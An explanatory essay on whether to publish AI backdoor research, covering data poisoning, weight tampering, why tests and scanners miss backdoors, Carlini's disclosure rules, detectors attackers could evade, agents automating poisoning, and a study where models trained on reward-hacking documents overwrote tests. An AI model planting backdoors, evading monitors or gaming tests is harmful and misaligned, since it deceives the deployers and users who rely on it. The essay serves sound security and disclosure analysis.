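# Publishing research on AI backdoors: the security risk and the case for collaborative red-teaming

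## What an AI backdoor is and what researchers publish about it

An AI backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that stays dormant until the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other feature. On every other input the model behaves normally. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first such attack to 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the pictures in an image classifier's training set and changed those pictures' labels. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen. The taxonomy also describes a later attack on facial recognition in which the triggers were sunglasses and earrings.

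Much of the newer work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, compares a trigger in these models to a secret password that only the attacker knows. The trigger does not have to be a word. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack, MetaBackdoor, whose trigger is the length of the input, so a long conversation can set it off without anyone typing anything odd. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model would visibly misbehave and users would grow suspicious.

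### One backdoor from start to finish

Suppose a company is training a coding assistant, a language model that writes and repairs programs. A prankster wants the assistant to write its comments (the plain-English notes beside the code) in rhyme whenever the phrase "marmalade ledger" appears, so he slips examples into the training data that pair the phrase with rhyming comments. Planting material in training data to make the trained model misbehave is called data poisoning.

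Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until that output resembles the examples. The assistant learns both general programming skills and the odd association through this process. An engineer inspecting the model would find only these numbers, with no written instruction to rhyme when the phrase appears.

The company tests the assistant on several thousand programming problems, none of which contains the phrase, and the assistant scores well. A bank adopts it, and it works normally for months. Then a programmer at the bank opens a file in which the prankster has left the words "marmalade ledger" and asks the assistant to fix a function. The fix is correct, but the comments rhyme. She copies the original faulty function into a new file without the phrase, asks again, and gets plain comments. Unless she connects the rhymes with the phrase,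 she will report a glitch that nobody at the company can reproduce.

The example would be harmful if the model produced a security hole instead of rhymes. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, built such a backdoor into an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download, inspect and alter. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model produce code that would let an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100.

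### The parties and the ways in

The company in the example is the developer, the organisation that trains the model. The bank is the deployer, which chooses a model and puts it to use, and the programmer is the user. The attacker plants the backdoor and knows the trigger. Researchers are in an awkward position because they have to carry out an attack to learn whether it works, normally on their own models. These roles also overlap. A deployer that trains a downloaded model further on its own documents takes on part of the developer's job and part of the developer's risk.

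A backdoor can get in through the original training data. Developers collect enormous amounts of public text, most of it written by strangers, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that anyone can put material online that may end up in a model's training set. In its experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. The developer decides what to collect and what to discard, so an attacker cannot be sure that the pages he plants will reach the training set.

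An attacker can also plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Organisations often buy these examples or gather them from the public. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) considers a data supplier who contributes a small fraction of the fine-tuning material and controls nothing else. The victim chooses the settings and runs the training, but the resulting model still has a backdoor. Alternatively, a third party can fine-tune the model and offer it for download. The third party then controls both the data and the training process, as Paxton-Fear did in her experiment.

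The attacker can also skip training and change the weights directly, before a supplier passes them on. Zeng, Severi and colleagues demonstrated this at Microsoft with a very small alteration, described in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). They point out that people often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy from a public hub rather than the original release. Anyone who can write to the stored file can make the change, including the supplier or an employee of the developer. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) adds anyone who has broken into an account, a development pipeline or a storage system. Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique.

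A deployer's own work on a model can even complete the attack. *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models. The backdoor's trigger has no effect until the victim has adapted the model to a new task by prompt learning, a method that takes little compute.

### Why a backdoor is neither a jailbreak nor a bug, and why tests miss it

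A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to restrict. The person typing it needs only ordinary access, and the prompt doesn't change the model. A backdoor requires earlier access to the training data or the weights, and an innocent user may later trigger it. The two overlap when an attacker plants a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it.

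Backdoors also differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Those instructions are in the text, so a defender who controls the input can try to filter them out. But Zeng and colleagues explain that benign content can trigger a backdoor in the weights.

A backdoor is harder to find than an ordinary bug because the attacker chooses its trigger conditions so that testers will not meet them. Bugs are accidental, so a broad enough set of tests has a fair chance of triggering them, and an engineer who can reproduce one can usually trace it to some piece of code. Malware scanners don't help much with backdoors. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which these scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights, where there is no malicious program to find.

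Ordinary testing measures how well a model does on a sample of typical inputs, and an attacker can add a backdoor with almost no effect on the result. Zeng and colleagues compared an altered version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with the original on a mathematics competition and a set of command-line tasks, and found similar scores. On the same model, the trigger produced the attacker's command in 51% to 84% of test cases, depending on how much data they had used to prepare the alteration. In one BadBone test, before any customisation, triggered images fooled the poisoned model 0.10% of the time, the same rate as for a clean model. Two well-known detection tools classified all six poisoned models as clean.

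Testers are unlikely to find a trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word phrases. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, which makes the search somewhat easier, but a tester who does not know whether the trigger is a phrase, a date or a length has no obvious place to begin.

Hilton and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied backdoor detection in theory, using a formal game. An attacker builds a model that matches the original almost everywhere but behaves differently on a secret input, the trigger. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether they are an ordinary model and input or a backdoored model and its trigger. If there is a limit on how far the two models may differ, a defender with unlimited computing power can win. When computing power is realistic, however, the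 attacker can win by using a construction that relies on a cryptographic key. A defender who knew the key could still win, so Hilton concludes that it may help to monitor how a model is built as well as inspect the finished product. Detection is harder in practice than in the game, because a bank that has just downloaded a model, for example, isn't given the suspicious input.

### What there is to publish

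"Publishing an attack" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how much work they leave for an attacker. From the least usable to the most, a researcher can release:

1. The fact that a weakness exists, for instance that a model can pass its tests and still carry a backdoor of a certain kind.
2. The method, in enough detail for a skilled reader to rebuild the attack.
3. The code, which spares the reader most of that rebuilding.
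4. The poisoned data, ready for someone to mix into a training set.
5. A backdoored model, ready to run.

*BackdoorLLM*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), is high on this list. It is a benchmark that covers eight attacks on language models, and they put the code and datasets online for anyone to extend. A 2023 demonstration that Zeng and colleagues recount belongs at the top of the list. The company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it would state one chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to the public hub Hugging Face.

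The order is approximate, since a published model whose trigger everyone knows may be less dangerous than code that produces new backdoored models. An attacker at least learns which approach is worth the effort, even from the items at the bottom of the list.

Defences fall into three groups. Data filtering is meant to remove poisoned examples before training. Vassilev and colleagues report that it works better when the poison makes up a relatively large share of the data, which a careful attacker will avoid. Detection involves examining a finished model, either to reconstruct the trigger or to find abnormalities in the weights. Removal is meant to eliminate a backdoor through further training or by cutting out suspect parts of the network. It is unreliable because some backdoors survive safety training, and in the BadBone tests one removal tool suppressed the backdoor but left the model too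 degraded to rely on. Li and colleagues tried seven defences and found them largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that switch off a model's refusals.

Developers can also disclose defenses in stages. A developer can announce only that it filters its data, publish the filtering method, or release a working tool. Microsoft has described a scanner for open-weight models and the three signs it uses to detect backdoors. Defenders can build on that description, but attackers can also use it to try to design backdoors that don't show those signs.

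Defence research is also hard to separate from attack research, because testing a detector requires backdoored models. Microsoft planted backdoors in its own models to test the scanner. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector on altered models too, and report that it caught 91.4% of them and raised false alarms on 9.7% of clean ones. Other researchers can check these figures only if they have the altered models or the means to make them, so making a defence fully checkable means sharing material that could also help an attacker.

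### When to publish, and to whom

Researchers have to decide what to release, when, and to whom. Full disclosure means publishing a weakness at once, with enough detail for others to reproduce it. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix the weakness, then publishing after an agreed delay. Withholding means keeping back some or all of a finding, such as the code, the poisoned data or the method. A researcher can combine these approaches, for example by describing an attack in full but never releasing the data.

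The Microsoft work on altered weights followed something close to coordinated disclosure. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, devised the core of the attack in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues told security teams at Microsoft and at outside organisations, spent the following months testing the attack and developing defences, then released a paper and code. They recommend that other researchers consider doing the same when a weakness is severe, and they base this approach on the computer emergency response teams that handle flaws in conventional software.

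Disclosure practices borrowed from conventional software security do not fit AI backdoors perfectly. A conventional flaw usually has an owner who can issue a corrected version. MetaBackdoor exploits a basic property of how language models work, so it has no comparable fix, and copies of an open-weight model may be running in places nobody has recorded. It is not always clear whom a researcher should warn, or what the recipient could do about it.

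People disagree about whether publishing ways to plant and find backdoors helps attackers more than it helps the developers, deployers and users affected by backdoors. The main questions are how much detail to release and who should get it first. Some also want attackers and defenders to test models together under agreed terms and share the findings first with people who can act on them.

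## The case for publishing attacks and defences

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, set out much of the case for openness in *Why I attack* (2024). He was replying to Ben Zhao, a computer science professor at the University of Chicago, who had criticised him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini had broken several defences published by Zhao's group, and he took Zhao's complaint to be that he did not care about improving security. Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles. But he also has a rule for deciding when to make a weakness public, which he illustrates with cases going back to his time as a student.

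### Whether anyone can fix it

The rule depends on how hard the weakness is to fix, which Carlini treats as a spectrum. Patchable weaknesses, at one end, are those the owner of a system can fix so that nobody can exploit them any more. The usual example is a flaw in a website. Once the operator corrects the code on its own server, every visitor is safe, including those who never hear about the flaw. Publishing before the correction would let attackers use the flaw and would help visitors very little, so the researcher should tell the operator and wait for the fix before publishing.

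Some weaknesses can't be usefully fixed. Suppose someone found a way to read data encrypted with AES, a standard cipher. Engineers could design a replacement, but huge quantities of AES-encrypted data are already online, and anyone who had kept a copy could read it. Delaying publication wouldn't protect that data, and in the meantime people would keep encrypting new files with a broken cipher. Carlini concludes that a researcher should publish such a weakness quickly, perhaps after warning the most prominent targets.

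Delaying publication therefore prevents some harm if the owner is going to fix the system, but it harms people who start or continue to rely on the system because nobody has warned them. Carlini doesn't claim that weighing these harms settles every case. He accepts that a researcher perhaps shouldn't publish something that would get a person killed, then asks whether that would still be true if staying silent would kill five people.

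### How he handled his own findings

One of the first weaknesses Carlini found was in the enrolment system at Berkeley, where he was a first-year student. He could change another student's enrolment if that student visited a web page he controlled. He could have combined this with a flaw in the university's email program to send a message that withdrew every student who opened it. The weakness could be patched in principle, but the system dated from when students enrolled by telephone, and the people who had built it were gone.

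He kept quiet for four years. An attacker could have used the flaw immediately, while the university would have needed a long time to fix it. A warning would also not have helped the people at risk, because students had to use the system and no other university was likely to adopt it.

Machine learning had no settled customs of this kind when he began attacking models in 2018. Hardly anyone was using the models, so he told their authors and published. By the time he and his colleagues worked on data poisoning, models were widely used, so the researchers took more care. Some image datasets contained links to web domains whose registrations had expired. For under $100, an attacker could buy expired domains and replace the pictures, and anyone who then trained a model on the dataset would be using the attacker's pictures. The researchers told the datasets' owners and published only after the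 owners had added integrity checks, which detect when a file has changed.

Carlini has also spent years showing how to recover private training data from finished models. He normally publishes this work straight away, because a developer who has released a model trained on sensitive records can't undo the release, and another developer may be about to make the same mistake. When he and his colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, however, they gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing, because OpenAI ran the service and could change it.

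### The break of Glaze

Glaze is a free tool from Zhao's group for artists who worry that an image generator will copy their style. It makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the wrong style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, tested Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024).

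Researchers trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures from each of ten artists. Paid annotators then compared its imitations with imitations made from unprotected pictures. The score is how often they preferred the imitations made from protected pictures, so it would be about 50% if the protection had no effect and close to zero if it worked very well. The best single method of getting round the protection had a median score above 40% against every protection tool. One tool, Glaze, scored 30% even when the researchers merely used a different standard training script and did not try to get round it. They calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied a score of at most 10%. Most of their methods relied on software that existed before the protections did, so forgers may have been using these methods from the beginning.

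Carlini puts Glaze with AES at the unpatchable end of the spectrum. An artist who has posted a picture can't update the copies that other people have downloaded. A forger can collect pictures now, wait for someone to break the protection, and then train a model on them. Carlini and his co-authors gave Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but they didn't wait for a new version of Glaze before publishing. He argues that with each day of delay, more artists might have posted work believing it was safe.

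The Glaze team thanked the researchers for telling it before they published. It confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of the tool, but said the attack often damaged the pictures, especially faces and textured art. It then released version 2.1, with some added resistance. The team disagreed mainly with what it took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It replied that virus scanners and spam filters are also imperfect, and people are right to use them. It argued that artists are losing work now, that most of them understand the contest with attackers is ongoing, and that they will treat their pictures again when a better version comes out. The team had never promised more than imperfect protection, and it describes Glaze as a temporary measure while the law catches up.

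The comparison with spam filters is weak on the point Carlini cares about. When a spam filter fails, the spam it has already blocked stays blocked, but breaking a version of Glaze exposes every picture artists have already treated with it. Artists can treat their pictures again, but Hönig and colleagues point out that the old versions may survive in internet archives.

Whether the tool leaves artists better off depends on what they would have done without it. Hönig and colleagues worry about an artist who posts work only because she trusts the protection. The Glaze team has in mind artists who need an online portfolio to earn a living and would post anyway. A partial defence mostly helps these artists, though it slightly degrades their pictures. Neither side offers figures on how many artists are in each position.

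Carlini also overstates his case when he calls early publication "strictly better", because a paper can teach the method to forgers who hadn't worked it out. He can reply that the method was simple and the software already public, which makes this risk small but doesn't eliminate it.

Warnings also don't reach everyone. In June 2025 another international team reported critical weaknesses in Glaze and a similar tool, NightShade, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). By then people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. That total includes downloads from before the 2024 paper, so it doesn't measure how many artists ignored the paper's warning.

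### Why publish after the owner has fixed the flaw

The spectrum explains when to publish, but not why a researcher should publish at all once the owner has dealt with the problem. In the early 2010s, Carlini found and reported about a hundred flaws in websites. He left most of them unpublished because nobody else had anything to learn from them.

He takes a different view when a flaw belongs to a new class. In his first research project, he and his future doctoral supervisor found that over half of the Chrome extensions they studied were open to attack. They let the developers fix the individual flaws and then published, because the next developer would otherwise make the same mistake. He gives the same reason for publishing the attack that used expired domains. The owners of those datasets could add checks, but no single organisation could end poisoning, and whoever built the next dataset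 needed to know about it.

Data privacy offers a precedent. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how organisations used to publish supposedly anonymous records, such as the viewing histories of Netflix customers. Some people raised general concerns early on, but organisations changed the practice only after researchers showed that they could identify people in the published data. Organisations now seem less willing to release such records. The demonstrations came too late for people whose data was already online, but they are probably the best historical evidence for publishing a working attack, and not only reporting that a weakness exists.

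Carlini also expects other people to find what he finds. He once found a way to steal part of the model behind ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. The attack followed from fairly simple facts about language models and linear algebra, so he thought someone else was bound to discover it and might keep it secret for their own gain. OpenAI fixed the weakness and he published the attack. A week later someone else, who had found it independently, published it too. This shows that rediscovery can be fast, but it is only one case and the other discoverer also chose to publish, so it is little evidence of how often criminals find attacks first.

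In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that the people who know how easy an attack is are not going to write papers about it. Someone who profits from an attack has good reason to keep quiet. If researchers keep quiet too, developers who read the literature will conclude that the attack is harder than it is. Paxton-Fear's backdoor is useful to defenders mainly because it helps prevent this mistake, since they can judge from its low price which attackers to worry about.

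### Defences that nobody has tried to break

A company that trusts a bad defence may give a model access to customer records or payment systems that it would have kept out of reach if it had known it had no defence. This false-confidence argument supports publishing defences as much as attacks, because outsiders can't properly test a defence without its details.

*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence from one of the leading security conferences. The defence was meant to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Its developers tested it on images of handwritten digits, letting the attacker change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They claimed that the classifier was still right more than 60% of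 the time.

That is impossible, because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, since no pixel is further than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. A classifier that sees only grey can do no better than guess among ten digits, so its accuracy can't exceed 10%. The reviewers had missed this. Carlini changed one line of the authors' test code and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. The authors then added a component that their paper had never described. He broke that version, and a third one they sent, by changing one line each time.

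He had broken over 30 published defences by then. He says hundreds of other people could do the same work, and he can't understand why so few try. If he is right, the fact that nobody has broken a particular defence is weak evidence that it works, because quite possibly nobody has tried.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested the argument on a larger scale, using 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, usually after trying a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the defences, a standard set of ready-made attacks succeeded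 as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran an open competition with over 500 participants, and the human attackers succeeded in every scenario they faced.

They gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold, not how much effort it would take to break. The results therefore show that the original figures were almost no guide to how the defences would perform against a determined attacker, but not that all 12 are useless against a casual one. Even a defence with a respectable score can fail against someone patient. Carlini says in the interview that if a defence holds 70% of the time, he only has to try about four times. If the attempts are independent, four tries give him a 76% chance of at least one success.

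None of the 12 defences was against backdoors, but Nasr and colleagues, citing earlier work, list backdoor defences among the areas where researchers keep breaking what others have published. A backdoor detector's catch rate, such as the one Zeng and colleagues reported, applies to the altered models in the test, and an attacker who has read the paper may build a different kind of model. Much of this evidence comes from Carlini and his co-authors, who choose which defences to attack and may well choose weak ones. But the Glaze team reproduced part of the attack on its own tool, and anyone who doubts the one-line breaks can run the code.

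### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea that a defence should survive publication is much older than machine learning. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later summarised this as the maxim that the enemy knows the system. Modern ciphers follow the principle by making the method public and keeping only the key secret, because users can easily replace a stolen key.

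Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design helps a little, since an attacker must first work out how the system operates, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has written about it, and an owner who keeps outsiders away loses the people who might have reported it. For this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology chooses new cryptographic methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description. But Hall and colleagues also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

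Zhao's group made Glaze free but kept its source code closed, saying this would "raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Hönig and colleagues broke Glaze without access to the code. The secrecy may still have deterred less skilled attackers, and the group claimed no more for it than that.

The principle fits trained models less neatly than it fits ciphers. A cipher's public method is separate from its secret key. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so nobody can fully describe the system without disclosing data that may be private. Hall and colleagues also point out that publishing the measure a system uses can make the measure less useful, a problem for which they know of no good equivalent in security. Microsoft took this risk when it published the signs that its backdoor scanner uses. Hall and colleagues still lean towards disclosure, because nobody can properly analyse a system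 if its description leaves out the measures it uses.

With backdoors, the attacker holds the key, and the defender has no comparable secret. In Hilton's cryptographic construction, the backdoor would stay hidden even if the attacker published the whole method. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives defenders a good way to test a detector, by assuming that the attacker has read about it, but it does not guarantee that any detector will pass.

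### Where backdoors fall on the spectrum

Carlini wrote about poisoning, not backdoors specifically, so his rule needs some interpretation here. How it applies depends largely on what the researcher has found.

A hole in a data pipeline can be fixed, as the expired domains were. The researcher can tell the people who maintain the data, wait for the repair and then publish. But the repair protects only models trained afterwards. A model trained the month before may already contain a backdoor, which the new checks will not remove.

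When researchers find a backdoor in a particular model, how they should disclose it depends on where the model runs. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT, so delaying publication by about 90 days makes sense. The developer of an open-weight model can post a clean version but cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, altered and passed on. This resembles the AES case, but the argument for an early warning is stronger. A thief who has copied an encrypted file can read it once the cipher is broken, whatever the owner does, whereas a deployer who is warned before anyone triggers a backdoor can switch the model off. The warning helps only if the deployer knows which model it is running and has a replacement. Otherwise, it is in the same position as the Berkeley students, whom Carlini thought it pointless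 to warn.

The spectrum also describes only when to disclose and leaves open how much. A researcher could name the affected model on the first day and withhold the trigger. Deployers can act on the name alone, but anyone who learns the trigger can use it against deployers who haven't acted yet.

The hardest case is a new general method of planting backdoors, such as MetaBackdoor, which no single owner can fix. Carlini's rule would treat it as unpatchable and recommend immediate publication. But his reasoning about AES and Glaze depended on people already being exposed, because their encrypted files or treated pictures were online and delaying publication could not bring them back. A new planting method may have no victims yet. Some of the first could be people whose attackers learned the method from the paper, and a delay would protect them for a while even if no patch ever came.

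The case for publishing such a method then rests on Carlini's other arguments, that developers about to train their next model need to know about it and that someone else will probably find it soon. Both are reasonable, but neither requires publishing it on the day it is discovered. Zeng and colleagues used their delay partly to build defences. Time to build a detector is a good reason to wait even when nobody can supply a patch, and Carlini's spectrum does not account for this reason.

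## The case for withholding some or all of the details

Holding back a new method of planting backdoors while someone builds a detector makes sense only if attackers would gain from reading about it sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it.

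Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard, and three of them fit backdoor research. Specific details can create a data hazard. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a ready-made poisoned dataset is a much milder case. A general idea can be hazardous without the details, such as the idea that a conversation's length can work as a trigger. Drawing attention to information can also be hazardous, even if it was already public, because it helps attackers find the one paper worth reading among a thousand. A researcher who publishes a paper but withholds the poisoned data removes only the data hazard. Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should generally suppress hazardous information, since ignorance does harm too.

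### Weaknesses that nobody owns

Sometimes the weakness comes from how developers train a whole class of models. No single company can then issue a fix, and attackers have a long head start on defenders.

Masked diffusion language models are an example. Most language models write one word after another, but these start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on them called ShadowMask, which alters the training procedure as well as the data. In one test with 0.5% of the training examples poisoned, the model attacked with ShadowMask produced the attacker's text every time the trigger appeared, compared with 63% of the time for ordinary data poisoning.

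Nobody had yet established backdoor defences for this type of model, so the researchers tried some general ones. One was to paraphrase the user's prompt to try to disrupt the trigger. With paraphrasing, the attack on a larger model still worked 95% of the time, and the share of acceptable answers fell from 83% to 66%. The paper therefore gave readers a tested attack before a good defence existed. Defenders have to invent one, test it and persuade developers to use it, and deployers then have to replace their models. That could easily take months, whereas attackers have sometimes exploited flaws in conventional software within days of publication.

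But if nobody is responsible for fixing a weakness, there is nobody obvious to warn in private. If Cao and colleagues had waited 90 days to publish, it isn't clear who would have used that time to build a defence. Most of the people who might build one will first hear of the problem from the paper. The timing was also fairly good because masked diffusion models are still new. After a long delay, more deployers might have had a model to replace.

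The attacker's head start is also shorter than it looks, because ShadowMask works only for someone who controls the training, and that person must then persuade others to use the resulting model. Delay is easiest to defend when the researcher can name the people who will use the time, as Zeng and colleagues could at Microsoft, and much harder when the details are simply kept quiet.

### Detectors that show attackers what to avoid

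Publishing a defence can also help attackers. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for what different backdoors have in common. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and recorded which features changed most. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors they compared.

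These features mattered for other backdoors too. When the researchers suppressed one of them, the success rate of a backdoor they had not used in the search fell by 96%. They also trained a detector on a single backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, across six models. Its average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A related defence, which blocks the features during training, reduced one attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%.

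Mahmoud and colleagues accept that an attacker could use these findings to design a backdoor that avoids the monitored features. They identify the five features by number, and anyone can download the autoencoders, so an attacker could check whether a backdoor shows up in those features before releasing the model. They also report where their method is weakest, which is good research practice but gives attackers useful information. For a backdoor they planted by editing the weights directly, suppressing the most effective of the five features cut the success rate by only 42%.

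Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested the detector against adaptive attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it until someone does. Keeping the features secret would have made the detector harder to evade for a while, but it would also have kept outsiders from running that test.

One compromise would be to publish the method while each deployer keeps secret which features it monitors, as users of a cipher keep the key secret. This would probably help less than it does with ciphers. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of a shared mechanism even without autoencoders, by comparing a model's average activity on triggered and clean prompts. A backdoor that avoided this mechanism might escape detectors that monitor different sets of features. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite *Neural Chameleons* (2025), in which McGuinness and colleagues found that language models can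 learn to hide from monitors they have never encountered, so keeping a monitor secret is little protection against a model that can do this.

### Agents that do the skilled work

Turning a paper into a working attack has usually taken some skill. AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps, may make much of that skill unnecessary.

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a topic and a behaviour to plant. The agent picked a natural-sounding trigger, wrote the poisoned examples, revised or discarded the clumsy ones, and started the fine-tuning. The main result was a success rate above 90% with 200 poisoned examples. A complete run with 100 examples took about 21 minutes, whereas Paxton-Fear, a specialist, needed about an hour for hers. The agent's run cost roughly 30 cents in computing time and two cents in calls to GPT-4o-mini, a small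 model released in 2024.

The results were uneven. With 200 poisoned examples, one of three models repeated a planted falsehood only 63% of the time. In another scenario, the researchers tried to make a model that reviews scientific papers recommend any paper containing the trigger. The attack succeeded at most 56% of the time, at a poisoning rate of 50%, and further fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely.

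Older, hand-made attacks also worked about as well as AutoBackdoor. In one test, the trigger was meant to make the model recommend a particular restaurant chain. On Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, four older methods succeeded 95% to 99% of the time, and AutoBackdoor 96%. AutoBackdoor's agent mainly saved labour and made the poisoned prompts harder to spot. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to pick out poisoned prompts, it caught nearly all of the crudest hand-made ones and 40% to 70% of the subtler ones, but only 5% to 8% of the agent's.

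In this experiment, the researchers designed the procedure and wrote the agent's instructions. The result shows that once an expert has prepared an attack this way, the next person needs very little skill to use it. It doesn't quite show that an agent can turn a stranger's paper into an attack. The experiment is therefore a good reason to withhold the procedure and instructions, but a weaker reason to withhold the findings.

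More capable agents would make publication riskier, but they would also make withholding less useful. If an agent can rebuild an attack from a written description, withholding only the code achieves little, and a cautious researcher would have to withhold the method too. But an agent that capable might devise the attack without the paper; a coding agent devised the core of Microsoft's attack on model weights. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for attacks that agents can carry out from instructions but could not yet have invented. Nobody knows how long any particular attack will stay in that category.

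### Papers as training data

Developers train models on public text, including research papers. A model trained on papers about backdoors might learn how to plant one or how to behave like a model that has one.

The most relevant experiment is Anthropic's *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by altering the tests a program has to pass. The researchers generated documents that described Claude as a frequent reward hacker but contained no demonstrations of the behaviour. Models trained on these documents became more likely to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and occasionally overwrote the tests in coding tasks.

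Text about a behaviour can therefore encourage that behaviour, but the study is limited evidence about backdoor papers. The researchers trained on a concentrated set of documents written for the purpose, whereas backdoor papers would make up a tiny part of a normal training set. Developers' usual further training removed the most serious behaviour, although some milder effects remained. The study also didn't involve backdoors, and a general discussion of backdoors doesn't give a model the link between a trigger and a behaviour.

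A poisoned dataset does supply that link. If a developer's collection software picked up a published one, a model trained on it could in principle acquire the backdoor. The argument about training data therefore supports withholding poisoned data much more than withholding papers. Even then, a researcher could publish the data in a password-protected archive with the password next to it, which would keep out most automated collectors but not people.

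### What backdoor researchers have held back

Researchers who published on backdoors between 2024 and 2026 made quite different decisions about what to release.

| Work | Code | Poisoned data | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues, August 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| *AutoBackdoor*, Li and colleagues, November 2025 | Planned | Planned, after "sanitizing" sensitive triggers | Unclear: weights "sanitized" before release |
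| *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao and colleagues, May 2026 | Link to a public codebase, but no automated attack pipeline | No | No |
| *Shared Latent Structures*, Mahmoud and colleagues, June 2026 | Yes, for finding the features and evaluating the results | No | No |

The two 2026 papers withheld more details than the earlier two, but four papers are too few to show a trend. The papers also differ in purpose. A benchmark is of little use if nobody can run it, but readers can learn a lot from a detector without the backdoored models used to build it.

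In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their release, but argue that rigorous benchmarking is critical to developing better defences. Several of the same researchers worked on *AutoBackdoor*, and they plan to add its code and datasets to the *BackdoorLLM* collection. *AutoBackdoor* doesn't explain what sanitising the triggers and weights would involve. It also includes the agent's instructions, so a reader can recover much of the procedure without the code.

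Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that withholding their backdoored models prevents little, since readers can rebuild them from published attack methods and the training details in the paper's appendix. Withholding them does stop people from simply downloading a finished backdoor, but it also makes some extra work for competent researchers who want to check the results. This seems a reasonable tradeoff when the attacks are already public.

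Cao and colleagues explain their decision at greater length. They follow the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of ethical principles for computer security research. They list who their work might affect, including developers, deployers, users, other researchers and attackers, and describe what these groups might gain or lose. They conclude that the benefits to defenders outweigh the risk of misuse, but they don't estimate how large either is, so the analysis mostly shows that they considered the question. They also say they used benign behaviours in their tests, yet one of their backdoors makes the model output a command that deletes a user's files.

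### What conferences ask for

Conferences have some power over what researchers release because researchers want to publish in them. The main conferences' 2025 rules mostly required authors to discuss the risks and let authors and reviewers decide what to release.

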